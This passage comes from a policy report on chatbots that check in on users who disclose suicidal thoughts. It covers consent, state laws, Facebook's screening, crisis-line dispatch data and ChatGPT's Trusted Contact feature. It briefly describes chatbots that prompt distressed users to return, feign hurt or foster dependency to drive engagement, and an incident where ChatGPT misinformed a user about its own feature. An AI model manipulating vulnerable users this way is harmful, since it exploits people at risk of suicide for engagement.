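| Response to "please stop" | The messages stop | The user gets another message, perhaps a hurt one |
| Distress when messages end | Little or none | Common, and the company uses it to win users back |

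The first row matters most, and measuring it requires a comparison group. A company would need to randomly withhold the message from some eligible users and ask both groups the same questions.

Researchers who build such systems also think engagement is a poor measure of success. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* that a system can take up more of people's time without improving their welfare. They recommend studying the cumulative effect of repeated messages instead of judging each one separately. They propose "interruption budgets," which limit how often a system may write, and "why now" explanations, which tell the user what prompted a message. An explanation might make a check-in less unsettling, but it could reveal to someone that software has classified them as suicidal.

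Another approach is to score each message for signs of dependence before sending it. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, had a model write several candidate replies and used other models to rate each one. The software then picked the reply with the highest total:

score = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

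"Autonomy" here means encouraging people to make their own decisions. The weights penalize coercion most and give relatively little credit for warmth, so a very kind reply that pressures the user will score badly. The researchers also built test conversations for problems such as "manipulative care," in which controlling or dependency-promoting replies look supportive. Their full method scored better than ordinary training, mainly because its replies were less coercive, but the dependency rating barely changed, from 2.33 to 2.30.

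This is still a long way from measuring dependence in people. The researchers generated the 2,000 training and test conversations artificially. In the only human comparison, one person preferred the new method's reply in 14 of 24 cases, and 24 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. Rating individual replies would also miss dependence that comes from frequent messaging, because a large number of individually harmless messages can still take up someone's evenings.

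### Washington's rule on prompting minors to return

Washington State has passed a law that restricts some of these messages. Governor Bob Ferguson signed House Bill 2225 on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). The law covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

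One part applies if the company knows that a user is under 18 or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The company must then take "reasonable measures" to prohibit manipulative techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The first technique listed is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship." Others include discouraging breaks, encouraging secrecy from parents and pretending to be hurt when a user wants to leave.

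The Senate amended the bill before it passed but did not change this item. The wording is the same in the version the House first approved, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), and in the final text quoted by Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. Neither version makes an exception for safety check-ins.

Imagine that a 16-year-old tells a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts on Monday and does not open the app on Tuesday. The company considers sending one of two messages:

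- "I've been thinking about you. Come back and talk whenever you need me."
- "Yesterday sounded very hard. You can call or text 988 at any time, and it may help to tell an adult you trust."

The first is almost exactly what the law describes. The second is probably allowed, because it directs the user to other people and does not ask them to return. Many real check-ins would fall between the two. For example, "How are you feeling today?" expresses concern, but the user can only answer by going back to the chatbot.

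Whether such a question is legal may depend on how courts read the list. If they read it strictly, every listed technique is manipulative by definition, so any prompt to return for support is prohibited. If they read it more loosely, a prompt counts only if it causes the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship, which a single question after a crisis might not do. The "reasonable measures" standard also does not require companies to prevent every such message.

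A separate section requires operators to have a protocol for "detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts in users of any age. The minimum requirements cover only detecting statements about such thoughts, referring the user to crisis services and preventing harmful content. None of these involves messaging the user again later, though a company could argue that a follow-up the next day is part of "addressing" the thoughts.

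Companies therefore have a legal reason not to send check-ins, because a badly worded one sent to a minor could lead to a lawsuit, while sending nothing after the initial referral appears to comply with the law. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, note that individuals can sue under the law and that some of its terms are undefined. Before the bill passed, the Reason Foundation's testimony, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), asked for objective requirements tied to specific product features. Lawmakers could write an exception for check-ins that way, for example by allowing a fixed number of messages that refer a minor to human help and do not open a conversation.

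Pinto and Nalaschi argue that the law's definition could extend beyond products sold as companions to many common chatbots, if they recognize users between sessions. This matters because people also use general-purpose chatbots for support. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) recruited US adults who used chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health, and every participant used a general-purpose one.

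Washington's law does not restrict prompts for adults to return to a chatbot. A company could legally send the first message above to an 18-year-old the day after a crisis. It could also send it to a younger user whose age it doesn't know, unless the chatbot is directed to minors.

Oregon's new law, which takes effect on the same day, treats unprompted messages differently. According to Gluck's comparison, its definition of an AI companion includes asking "unprompted or unsolicited questions" about emotional topics, remembering the user and keeping up a personal dialogue. A company that adds emotional check-ins to an ordinary assistant could therefore bring that assistant under the law. Oregon also bars companies from using rewards to maximize minors' engagement and from answering a minor's goodbye with guilt or simulated distress, but it does not list prompting minors to return among the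 banned techniques. California's law, in force since January 2026, has no rules on engagement techniques.

Oregon exempts software that only supports patient care in a facility, which might cover a hospital's automated follow-up with its own patients. Washington has no patient-care exemption. A hospital there could argue that its system qualifies for the exemption for software that serves only operational purposes, but that exemption does not apply to a chatbot that sustains a relationship and is likely to draw emotional responses. A hospital that wants to send caring messages to teenagers after discharge would face less legal risk with fixed one-way texts than with a chatbot that retains information about them.

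## Consent to being contacted, from the first trials to chatbots

A check-in can be legal and well meant without the recipient's consent. The programs described so far handled consent very differently. Motto's patients apparently had no warning that letters would come. Doctors in Newcastle asked for written consent before sending anyone a postcard. The Veterans Crisis Line wrote to every eligible veteran it could identify and stopped if asked. Always asking first would respect people's choices, but it might miss those who turn down help, the group in which letters first seemed to work.

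### Who agreed to what

| Program | What people agreed to before the first message | What nobody asked them about |
|---|---|---|
| Motto's letters | An interview in the hospital | The letters and random assignment |
| Newcastle postcards | The postcards, in writing | Random assignment |
| SPOT | Nothing | Random assignment and the invitations |
| Crisis-line letters | Nothing | The letters and the random choice of signature |

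Motto's patients gave oral consent in the hospital. According to *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention*, staff told them that the team wanted to understand their difficulties, that they would be identified in the data only by number, that the hospital would require no special procedures beyond the interview, and that they could decline. A university committee approved the project. One patient wrote back in surprise, "I thought that when a patient left the hospital your concern ended there." That surprise may have been part of the letters' effect. A letter is weaker proof that anybody thought of you if you signed a form to receive it, so asking first could change how well it works. None of the trials compared expected letters with unexpected ones.

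In Newcastle, the doctor on duty entered each patient's details into a handheld computer, saw which group the patient was in, and asked for consent only from those assigned to receive postcards. Carter and colleagues report that 302 of 378 agreed. The team excluded 60 of the 922 patients it assessed because they were unable to consent.

Researchers have two main reasons for using a Zelen design, in which they randomize people first and ask for consent afterward. The first is that patients face a simpler question, because staff offer one specific thing and the patient says yes or no. *The ACCESS study*, the protocol for a trial of problem-solving therapy after self-harm, argues that people in crisis in an emergency room should not have to understand randomization before they can accept help. The second reason is that people who hear about a service and then don't get it may be disappointed,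 which could affect their results. In their review of Zelen designs, Simon and colleagues accept the drawback that many patients might expect a say in the decision even if it does them no harm.

Other teams asked all participants for consent. Luxton and colleagues made informed consent a condition of joining their email trial. In the Manchester pilot, patients received an information pack by post, with a number to call or text if they did not want a researcher to phone them. Researchers phoned the rest to ask for their consent.

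### What the ethics boards accepted

A US ethics board can waive prior consent only if the research adds no more than minimal risk. Because SPOT enrolled people who were already at risk of suicide, its researchers discussed this requirement at length with their health systems' boards and the federal office that oversees research on people. Simon and colleagues explain in the trial's protocol that they distinguished the danger patients already faced from any danger the study added. The usual-care group would get the treatment they would have had anyway, and the others would get an offer they could refuse, in a message that identified the program as research and promised no benefit.

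Some people also complained to the researchers that repeated invitations were intrusive, while others complained that the outreach was too weak for patients at known risk. After consulting people who had been suicidal, the researchers settled on three rounds of invitations as a compromise, and they did not write again to anyone who declined.

The results make the "minimal risk" argument look weaker. People offered skills training harmed themselves more often than those offered nothing, so an offer can apparently carry a real risk even when people are free to refuse it. The boards could not have known this, but a company that starts sending check-ins now has less excuse for assuming that an optional message is harmless.

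The crisis-line letters had no ethics review of this kind. According to the ISRCTN entry, the VA decided in February 2020 that the project was not research, because it was meant to improve the VA's own services rather than add to general scientific knowledge. The team then randomized more than 100,000 veterans and published the results. The VA's decision is fairly easy to defend for the comparison of signatures, since everyone was due to receive letters, but harder for the later test in which half of the repeat callers got no extra letters. The registry entry did not include that test until 2022.

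Veterans could ask the VA to stop the letters. According to ISRCTN, veterans in the program for those whose records no longer carry a high-risk flag could do the same. People who contacted the crisis line anonymously got no letters, but they could choose anonymity for that reason only if they knew that giving a name would lead to letters.

Messages can also be sent without consent if they count as routine care. For *Evaluating the acceptability, feasibility, and appropriateness of treatment engagement strategies*, an ethics board let researchers send caring messages to 59 primary care patients on this basis and required consent only for the survey that followed. The argument is reasonable for a clinic writing to its own patients, but a chatbot company usually has no patients and provides no routine care that could include such messages.

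### What recipients think of the messages

In surveys, most people like the idea of being contacted. Suicide Prevention QUERI, a VA research program, reports that in a survey of 154 veterans in psychiatric hospitals, 85% said they would like caring contacts from at least one of the senders listed. The veterans most often preferred a mental health counselor or their primary care doctor, and they liked letters and postcards better than email or texts. The most popular schedule was once a month for a year.

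The 85% counts veterans who wanted contact from at least one sender on the list, so it includes a veteran who would welcome a card from their own counselor but dislike one from a stranger. About 23 of the 154 did not say they wanted contact from anyone on the list. The survey offers little support for messages from a chatbot, since the favorite senders were clinicians and the favorite medium was paper.

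Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Youth Most at Risk for Suicide Feel Supported by “Caring Contacts”* (2024) reports a survey of young patients who had received automated texts from the hospital for four months after discharge. More than 1,700 patients completed the program. Among survey respondents, 88% felt moderately to very supported, 83% felt moderately to very hopeful, and 86% would have liked the texts to continue.

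The hospital's announcement does not include a response rate, and satisfied people are often more likely to answer surveys. Suppose 1,000 people get texts and 700 of them like the messages. If 40% of those 700 fill in the survey but only 10% of the other 300 do, the hospital will receive 280 favorable answers and 30 unfavorable ones, and will report about 90% approval when the true figure is 70%. The survey may also have missed patients who stopped the texts early.

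Smaller studies have the same problem. Only 14 of the 59 primary care patients rated their messages, giving them an average of 4 out of 5 for acceptability. *Qualitative Evaluation of a Caring Letters Suicide Prevention Intervention* (2023) is based on interviews with 23 veterans who had received crisis-line letters. Most described a positive effect, and some suggested ways to make the letters feel more caring. One veteran quoted by Boston University said a letter "made me feel like maybe someone's finally listening to me." In New Zealand, *Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour* (2025) explored how people responded to a series of texts after suicidal behavior. Exploratory studies can show what people like or dislike, but they can't reliably show how common each reaction is.

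Requests to stop are a better sign of annoyance, though still an incomplete one. Among people sent Motto's letters, 3% asked for them to stop, as did about 2% in the Tehran greeting-card trial. Far more people said no when staff asked in advance. In Newcastle, 20% refused the postcards, and 13% to 22% declined the two SPOT programs. Effort is probably a large part of the reason, since people who dislike a letter can throw it away without telling anyone, but people given a consent form have to answer. They may also be refusing the research more than the postcards. The share of people who don't want messages probably lies between the two sets of figures.

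### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans released Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter users that drew strong objections for monitoring people without their consent. After someone signed up, the app scanned the public posts of everyone that person followed for phrases that suggested distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post and advice on how to help.

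The subscribers had consented, but the people whose posts the app scanned had not, and they were not told when it sent an alert about them. Critics, including many people with mental health problems, pointed out that a bully or stalker could sign up and learn when a target was most vulnerable. Some said they would stop writing openly about their feelings. Samaritans replied that the posts were already public, and then offered an opt-out, which did little for anyone who had never heard of the app. The charity suspended Radar in November, less than two weeks after the launch, and closed it permanently the following year.

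The posts were public, but their writers had not expected a charity to scan them for signs of suicide risk and alert their followers. The later Weibo project also scanned public comments without asking, but it wrote privately to the person who had posted, so it did not risk alerting a bully. A chatbot that checks in with its own user avoids that risk too. But someone who confides in a chatbot has not agreed to let software classify them as suicidal and contact them later.

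### Opt-in, opt-out or a question at the time

Under an opt-in rule, a chatbot writes only to people who have asked for check-ins, while under an opt-out rule it writes to anyone who seems at risk and has not refused. The choice matters because people who need help may not sign up. Motto's patients had all refused treatment or dropped out of it. But refusing treatment is different from refusing a friendly note, and nobody asked those patients whether they wanted letters, so the trial cannot show how many of them an opt-in rule would have missed.

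People who have opted in know why a message has arrived, can choose where it goes, and are less likely to be shocked by a false alarm. Requiring opt-in may also help users stay candid. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which people who used chatbots for mental health support deliberately disguised details because they feared for their privacy. If users learn that mentioning suicide triggers messages they did not ask for, some may stop mentioning it. But someone in despair is unlikely to look for a setting in a menu, so the share who opt in that way would probably be far smaller than the 80% who agreed when a doctor in Newcastle asked them directly.

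Supporters of an opt-out rule can point out that hospitals often follow up with patients without asking for separate permission, and that few people object. Some who do object change their minds. One of Motto's patients threw a letter away, regretted it, and was glad when the next one came. But a hospital has treated the person and has staff to read the replies, whereas a company may profit when a user returns. Overriding people's wishes is also hard to justify when the messages may not save lives. The University of Washington reported that the crisis-line letters, the largest program of this kind, had no impact on suicide attempts.

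A third option is to ask when the person discloses suicidal thoughts. The chatbot might say, "Would it be all right to send you one message tomorrow?" This reaches people who would never open the settings and leaves the decision with them, but they have to make it while in distress. Pendse and colleagues cite research showing that distress makes it harder to take in new information and easier to accept advice from an apparent authority. The person may therefore agree merely to comply, or may refuse out of shame.

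Users could also feel dismissed when a chatbot asks to check in later. Pendse and colleagues describe users who felt shocked and rejected when an automated safety mechanism restricted what they could discuss. The chatbot should therefore respond to what the person has said and give them a way to reach immediate help before it asks about checking in tomorrow. It can keep the question as simple as the one in a Zelen trial by offering one message and leaving any longer arrangement for a calmer day.

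For a chatbot, asking at the time looks like the best of the three, but this is a judgment, because no published trial appears to have compared ways of asking for consent to AI check-ins. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to an opt-in setting or a direct question. It would have to follow everyone afterward, including those who said no, because the number who accepted would not show whether the people at greatest risk were among them.

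### Instructions written while well

People can also decide before a crisis how they want to be treated during one. In mental health care, a document that records these wishes is called an advance directive. Pendse and colleagues propose an opt-in version for chatbots, in which users would describe the behavior that tends to mean they are in trouble, the help they would want and the people they are close to. They suggest inviting all users to do this, so that nobody feels singled out.

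For check-ins, a user could give a specific instruction, such as "If I've talked about suicide and then go quiet for two days, email me once at my private address. Don't mention what I said. If I don't answer, leave me alone for a week." This gives the company far better guidance than a general yes. The user could also name somebody to contact, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature allows.

The main obstacle is getting anyone to write a crisis plan. Pendse and colleagues cite an interview study in which none of the participants had first used a chatbot for mental health support, and several had started with help on programming. Few people would expect to fill in a crisis plan before asking for help with an everyday task. Pendse and colleagues also warn that extra steps could put people off seeking support, since ease of use is a large part of the appeal. The instructions in a plan also go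 out of date when a user moves in with someone or falls out with the person they named.

It is harder to know what to do if the user changes their mind during the crisis. Suppose someone wrote in March, "Keep checking on me even if I tell you to stop," and in June tells the chatbot to stop. The earlier instruction may reflect what they really want and the later one may be a symptom of the crisis, or they may have found the messages unhelpful. In a hospital, a clinician can examine the patient and judge whether they are able to decide. A chatbot has only text to go on, and the benefit of its messages is unproven, so it should normally follow the later instruction. A reasonable compromise would be to let users agree in advance to one more message, a day later, asking whether they still want the check-ins to end.

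### A user who goes silent

In a hypothetical case, an adult tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts on Monday but describes no plan and no immediate danger. The chatbot gives them the number of a crisis line. By Thursday, they have not opened the app again.

Silence alone is weak evidence that a user is in crisis. Suppose that 10,000 users have made a similar disclosure and that 1% of them are in a serious crisis by Thursday. If 60% of those in crisis and 30% of the others have gone silent, 60 silent users are in crisis and 2,970 are not. The risk among silent users is about 2%, twice the average, but the other 98% are busy, feeling better or tired of the app. The starting percentages are invented, and a company would need to link its records to later outcomes to find the real ones.

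What the chatbot should do depends on what the user said about being contacted:

- If the user asked for a check-in, the company should send it when it said it would. Someone who is waiting for a message may take its absence as proof that nobody cares. If they don't reply, the company should do only what they agreed to, which might be a second message or a call to a person they chose.
- If nobody asked the user, one message is defensible, because they have disclosed a danger and have not refused contact. It should ask for nothing. For example: "This is an automated message, and you don't need to reply. If things are still hard, you can call or text 988 at any time. We won't write again unless you ask us to." A longer series would need their agreement. A better solution would have been to ask on Monday.
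- If the user said no, the company should not send a check-in. They have made a clear choice, and ignoring it would give them a good reason to confide in nobody next time.

A refusal is not in itself a sign of greater danger, though leaving the person alone may seem reckless. Patients who declined SPOT's programs had the lowest risk of self-harm, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, and Motto's patients who refused treatment were also at lower risk than those who accepted it. These are averages, and some people who refuse will be in serious danger.

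The refusal also covers only check-ins. If the user returns and mentions suicide again, the chatbot should respond fully and may ask once more about following up. If the user had described a plan on Monday to act that night, the company would have had to consider involving a human straight away, even if the user had refused messages. For a user under 18 in Washington State, the company would also need to consider that state's rule on prompting minors to return.

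### Who else might see the message

The ISRCTN entry for the crisis-line letters warns that somebody other than the veteran might open one, even though opening another person's mail is illegal. The VA used colorful envelopes so that veterans could tell the cards from bills, but the colors may also have made the cards more noticeable to others in the house. Carter's team put its postcards in sealed envelopes.

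Other people can easily read a phone notification by accident. It can appear on a locked phone on the kitchen table or on a tablet the whole family uses. A line about "what you told us on Monday" could endanger a teenager whose parents don't know, or someone living with a violent partner. The company can keep the notification neutral and show the message only after the user unlocks the device. When it asks for consent, it can also ask whether this is a safe place to write. But people may ignore a neutral notification such as "You have a new message" because it looks like an advertisement.

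### When the messages should stop

A request to stop check-ins should take effect at once, however the user phrases it. It should also stop the company's ordinary notifications inviting the user back, since a person who has just asked not to be contacted will see little difference between these and check-ins.

The trials offer two models for contacting users who never reply. SPOT stopped after three rounds of invitations, while Motto's team kept writing for five years. Repeating an invitation adds pressure because each one requires a decision, so a chatbot that asks "How are you feeling?" should stop early. It has a better case for continuing without a response if it sends brief notes that need no reply and the user has agreed to them. It should set the number of notes in advance and tell the user which one is the last.

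## Passing an at-risk user on to a person, 2017 to 2026

Even when a user has agreed to check-ins, a message may not be enough. Someone may write that they plan to end their life that night, or answer a check-in with something alarming. The company then has to decide whether to involve another person, and whom. It can show a hotline number and leave the call to the user, alert a friend or parent, or ask the police to visit. In 2017, Facebook began using software to find users who might need such a visit, and in May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults name a friend for ChatGPT to alert. Neither company appears to have published evidence that its system prevents suicide attempts or deaths.

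### Facebook's software and police visits

Facebook users could already report posts that worried them, and trained staff reviewed the reports. In 2017 the company added software that looked for such posts without a report. According to Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, the software scored each post and its comments by how closely they resembled earlier confirmed cases. Friends tended to write comments like "Tell me where you are" under the most serious posts and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. The software combined these scores with details such as the time and day, because experts regard the early morning and Sundays as common times for suicidal thoughts.

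A staff member then reviewed each flagged post. If the author seemed at risk, Facebook showed them hotline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, staff could ask local authorities for a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe.

Early versions flagged too many harmless posts, such as jokes about homework. The engineers fixed much of this by training the software on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. These were better examples than ordinary posts because they resembled real warnings.

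Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported more than 100 wellness checks prompted by the software in one month. By September 2018 the total had passed 1,000. In early 2019, The London Economic reported around 3,500 calls to emergency services and said little was known about their outcomes.

A count of wellness checks shows only how often Facebook acted. To judge the system, outsiders would also need to know how many of the people visited were in danger, how many accepted help, and how many were frightened or hurt by a visit they didn't need. At least one visit appears to have been a mistake. Advisory Board (2019), summarizing a New York Times report, says police forced a woman to go to a hospital for screening although she told them she wasn't having suicidal thoughts.

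In 2019 the psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett argued in a medical journal that Facebook's screening of posts for suicide risk should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. Torous said the average user might not know the screening existed, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, replied that people in danger need help as fast as possible and that the company was committed to being more open. Facebook also said detecting such posts did not amount to collecting health data.

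The legal scholar Mason Marks wanted Facebook to do less of this screening. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Marks warned that calling the police could lead to warrantless home searches, violent confrontations and worse mental health. Toomey argued in *On Social Suicide Prevention* that regulating the software like medicine was misguided and alarmist.

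Toomey's argument is reasonable about prior approval, which could have delayed a useful tool. But Facebook could have asked police departments what they had found and published the totals without a regulator's permission. Without those figures, neither side could show whether the visits did more good than harm.

### When crisis lines send help without consent

Crisis lines have much longer experience with the same decision. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 centers that answer calls, texts and chats. Its policy tells counselors to contact emergency services only as a last resort, when someone at imminent risk cannot or will not act to stay safe, or when an attempt is already under way. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, collected reports from two groups of centers for 2019 to 2023:

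| | Local centers | National backup centers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Calls judged to involve imminent risk | 66,209 | 37,924 |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 10,125 |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 7,281 |
| Emergency services sent, person not found | 5,578 | 2,051 |

Counselors sent help without consent on about one call in 130. They did so for one in four callers they judged at imminent risk at the local centers, and one in five at the backup centers. A caller with mild distress therefore has little reason to expect the police, but someone who describes a plan for that night faces a substantial chance of an unwanted visit.

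The 988 Lifeline tells the public that over half of dispatches happen with the caller's consent. In these figures, counselors recorded consent for 46% of all dispatches. The share rises above half, to 53%, only if people whom responders could not find are left out. The totals may not represent the whole network, because the number of local centers sending in data fell from 92 at the start to 20 by late 2023.

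Centers differ in how often they send emergency services. In a sample of calls from 2007, one center did so on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of that gap, but Drapeau also found that centers needed a more consistent definition of imminent risk. A company that tells its reviewers to escalate "serious" cases will have the same problem unless it defines the word and checks that reviewers agree.

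The case for sending help is clearest when an attempt is in progress. Researchers who monitored calls to crisis centers in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 calls with an attempt in progress. Counselors sent emergency services on six of them and took no rescue action on ten. The Lifeline wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response. In a later study of eight centers in 2012, emergency services went out for about three-quarters of attempts in progress. These studies recorded what counselors did and were not designed to measure how many more people survived.

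Intervention also has known harms. The 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that an unnecessary intervention can leave someone with ambulance and hospital bills and lost wages, when money troubles may have contributed to the crisis. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one participant recalled officers who beat and handcuffed them, and two other officers who "treated me like a person." Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent.

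Fear of a police visit is far more common than the visits themselves. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults, 41% worried that 988 would send law enforcement if they used it, and 40% worried about being forced to go to a hospital. The poll doesn't show how many people avoided 988 because of these worries, but such fears can keep people from using a service that would have helped them, even if it almost never calls the police.

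The strongest evidence of harm concerns involuntary hospitalization, which may follow the visit. Economists studied people whom doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had evaluated for it. Some doctors hospitalize people more readily than others, and chance largely determines which doctor a person sees, so the economists could estimate the effect on "judgment calls," people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, hospitalization raised these people's risk of dying by suicide or overdose by 1 percentage point. The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025) describes this as more than doubling the risk over three months. The economists point to lost earnings and housing as possible reasons.

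deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the people in the hospital may simply have been sicker to begin with. The method is meant to avoid that problem, because it compares people according to the doctor they happened to see. The objection would hold if the stricter doctors tended to get the sicker patients. deBoer's other point, that deaths are too rare in the data for a firm conclusion, is harder to dismiss.

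Even if the result is right, it doesn't apply to someone whom every doctor would hospitalize, and it provides little evidence about sending an ambulance to an attempt in progress. It matters most for uncertain cases, which are also the cases software would flag most often.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's system sends the alert to someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the steps:

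1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role, and they have a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose somebody else.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
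4. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It explains that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no quotations or transcripts.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The feature covers personal accounts only, and OpenAI warns that it is not an emergency service.

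In effect, the company hands the check-in to a friend. The user agrees in advance, as in the crisis plans that Pendse and colleagues proposed, and chooses who will hear about it, which nobody could do with Samaritans Radar. ChatGPT also warns the user before any review, which gives them a chance to speak to the friend first. But because of the warning, a user who doesn't want the friend to know may stop confiding in ChatGPT.

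An hour is fast compared with a letter or a clinic, but slow for someone who is about to act, and the contact may be asleep or at work when the notice arrives. The notice gives few details to protect the user's privacy, but a friend who reads that suicide "came up" cannot tell whether to phone later or go over immediately. The notice therefore suggests calling emergency services if the contact is worried about immediate safety, so a friend with very little information may end up deciding whether to involve the police.

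The chosen person can also be part of the crisis. One respondent to the survey in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) said that their boyfriend was their only support and that they had turned to AI because the problem was with him. OpenAI allows only one contact per account. Allowing a second, or asking the user whether the contact is still the right person, would reduce the risk of alerting someone who no longer is.

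### Finding the feature

Trusted Contact can't help anyone who hasn't set it up. In September 2026, NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tested how users learn about the feature (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). Chatterjee, an editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen any mention of it, and a colleague who created a new account didn't see one either. When the colleague asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. It didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted.

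This was an informal test with a handful of people, and part of the confusion arose because Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. Raila said adoption was good but gave no numbers.

Suggesting the feature during a crisis is late, because the user has to open the settings and choose someone, and the feature doesn't work until that person accepts, which can take up to a week. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this when people create an account, much as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact.

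The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset to follow. Her organization had held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, and they wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. The participants already belonged to support groups, so they may be more willing than most to let somebody know.

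Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may refuse to name anyone for that reason. Lockman doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome this reluctance as a trained clinician would, but she still saw the feature as one more chance for human support. A company could test which invitations reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because total sign-ups would mostly reflect users who found it easy to ask for help.

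### Parents and other developers

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents before it launched Trusted Contact. A parent or guardian whose account is linked to a teenager's can get an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Unlike an adult using Trusted Contact, the teenager doesn't choose who gets the alert. A parent can usually do more than a friend, such as arrange treatment or stay home that night. But the alert could put a teenager in danger if the distress is about violence at home, or about a secret such as being gay in a hostile family.

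*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) lists further problems with protections for young people. Teenagers can misstate their age, and it isn't clear whether a 17-year-old should have the same privacy as a 13-year-old. One possible compromise is to let older teenagers name a second trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, for cases where a parent is the wrong person to tell.

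Saltz and Leibowicz also compared the main developers' practices as of February 2026, before Trusted Contact existed. Anthropic's software detected talk of suicide or self-harm in conversations with Claude and showed a banner with sources of help. Google's Gemini could direct a user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Meta gave outside developers a safety model that recognizes such content and left them to decide how to use it. xAI's Grok offered crisis resources, though reportedly not every time. DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention suicide or self-harm.

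As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company passed cases of self-harm to the police or connected users directly to a human helper. Staff did step in during the Therabot trial, but that was a supervised research project. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The difference from Facebook's approach makes sense, because someone who posts to hundreds of friends may hope they will respond, while someone may choose to type to a chatbot because nobody else will see it.

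### How many alarms would be false

Each of these responses depends on picking out the right users, which is difficult because so few are at risk in a given week. If OpenAI's 0.15% estimate is right, 1,500 of every 1,000,000 weekly users are at risk. The hypothetical detector described earlier, which catches 90% of them, is right about one time in eight if it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The result depends heavily on its specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it correctly leaves alone:

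| Among 1,000,000 weekly users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 150 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more than catching the last 150 people would, because there are 998,500 people the detector could wrongly flag. With 99% specificity, only 13% of its flags would be correct even if it missed nobody.

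Whether a flag justifies a response depends on how much harm the response does when the flag is wrong. If 12% of flags are right, there are 7.4 false alarms for every correct one, so responding does more good than harm only if it helps a person at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts someone who isn't. If 57% are right, it has to help only more than 0.74 times as much.

A gentle message could pass the first test, because sending it to someone who isn't suicidal may do little harm, and many people flagged by mistake will still be unhappy. But the harm has to be very small, because the benefit is unproven and SPOT's skills training may have increased self-harm. These are reasons to keep the message short and private, and to require nothing of the person who receives it.

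A notice to a friend requires much better accuracy, because the company can't take it back. Even if 57% of notices were correct, more than four in ten would be about a suicidal crisis that wasn't happening. If human reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirmed 10% of the others, the share of correct notices would rise from 12% to 55% at the lower specificity and from 57% to 92% at the higher one. But review would also raise the number of people missed to 285 of the 1,500 at risk. Reviewers may do worse than this, since they read the same words that the software misclassified.

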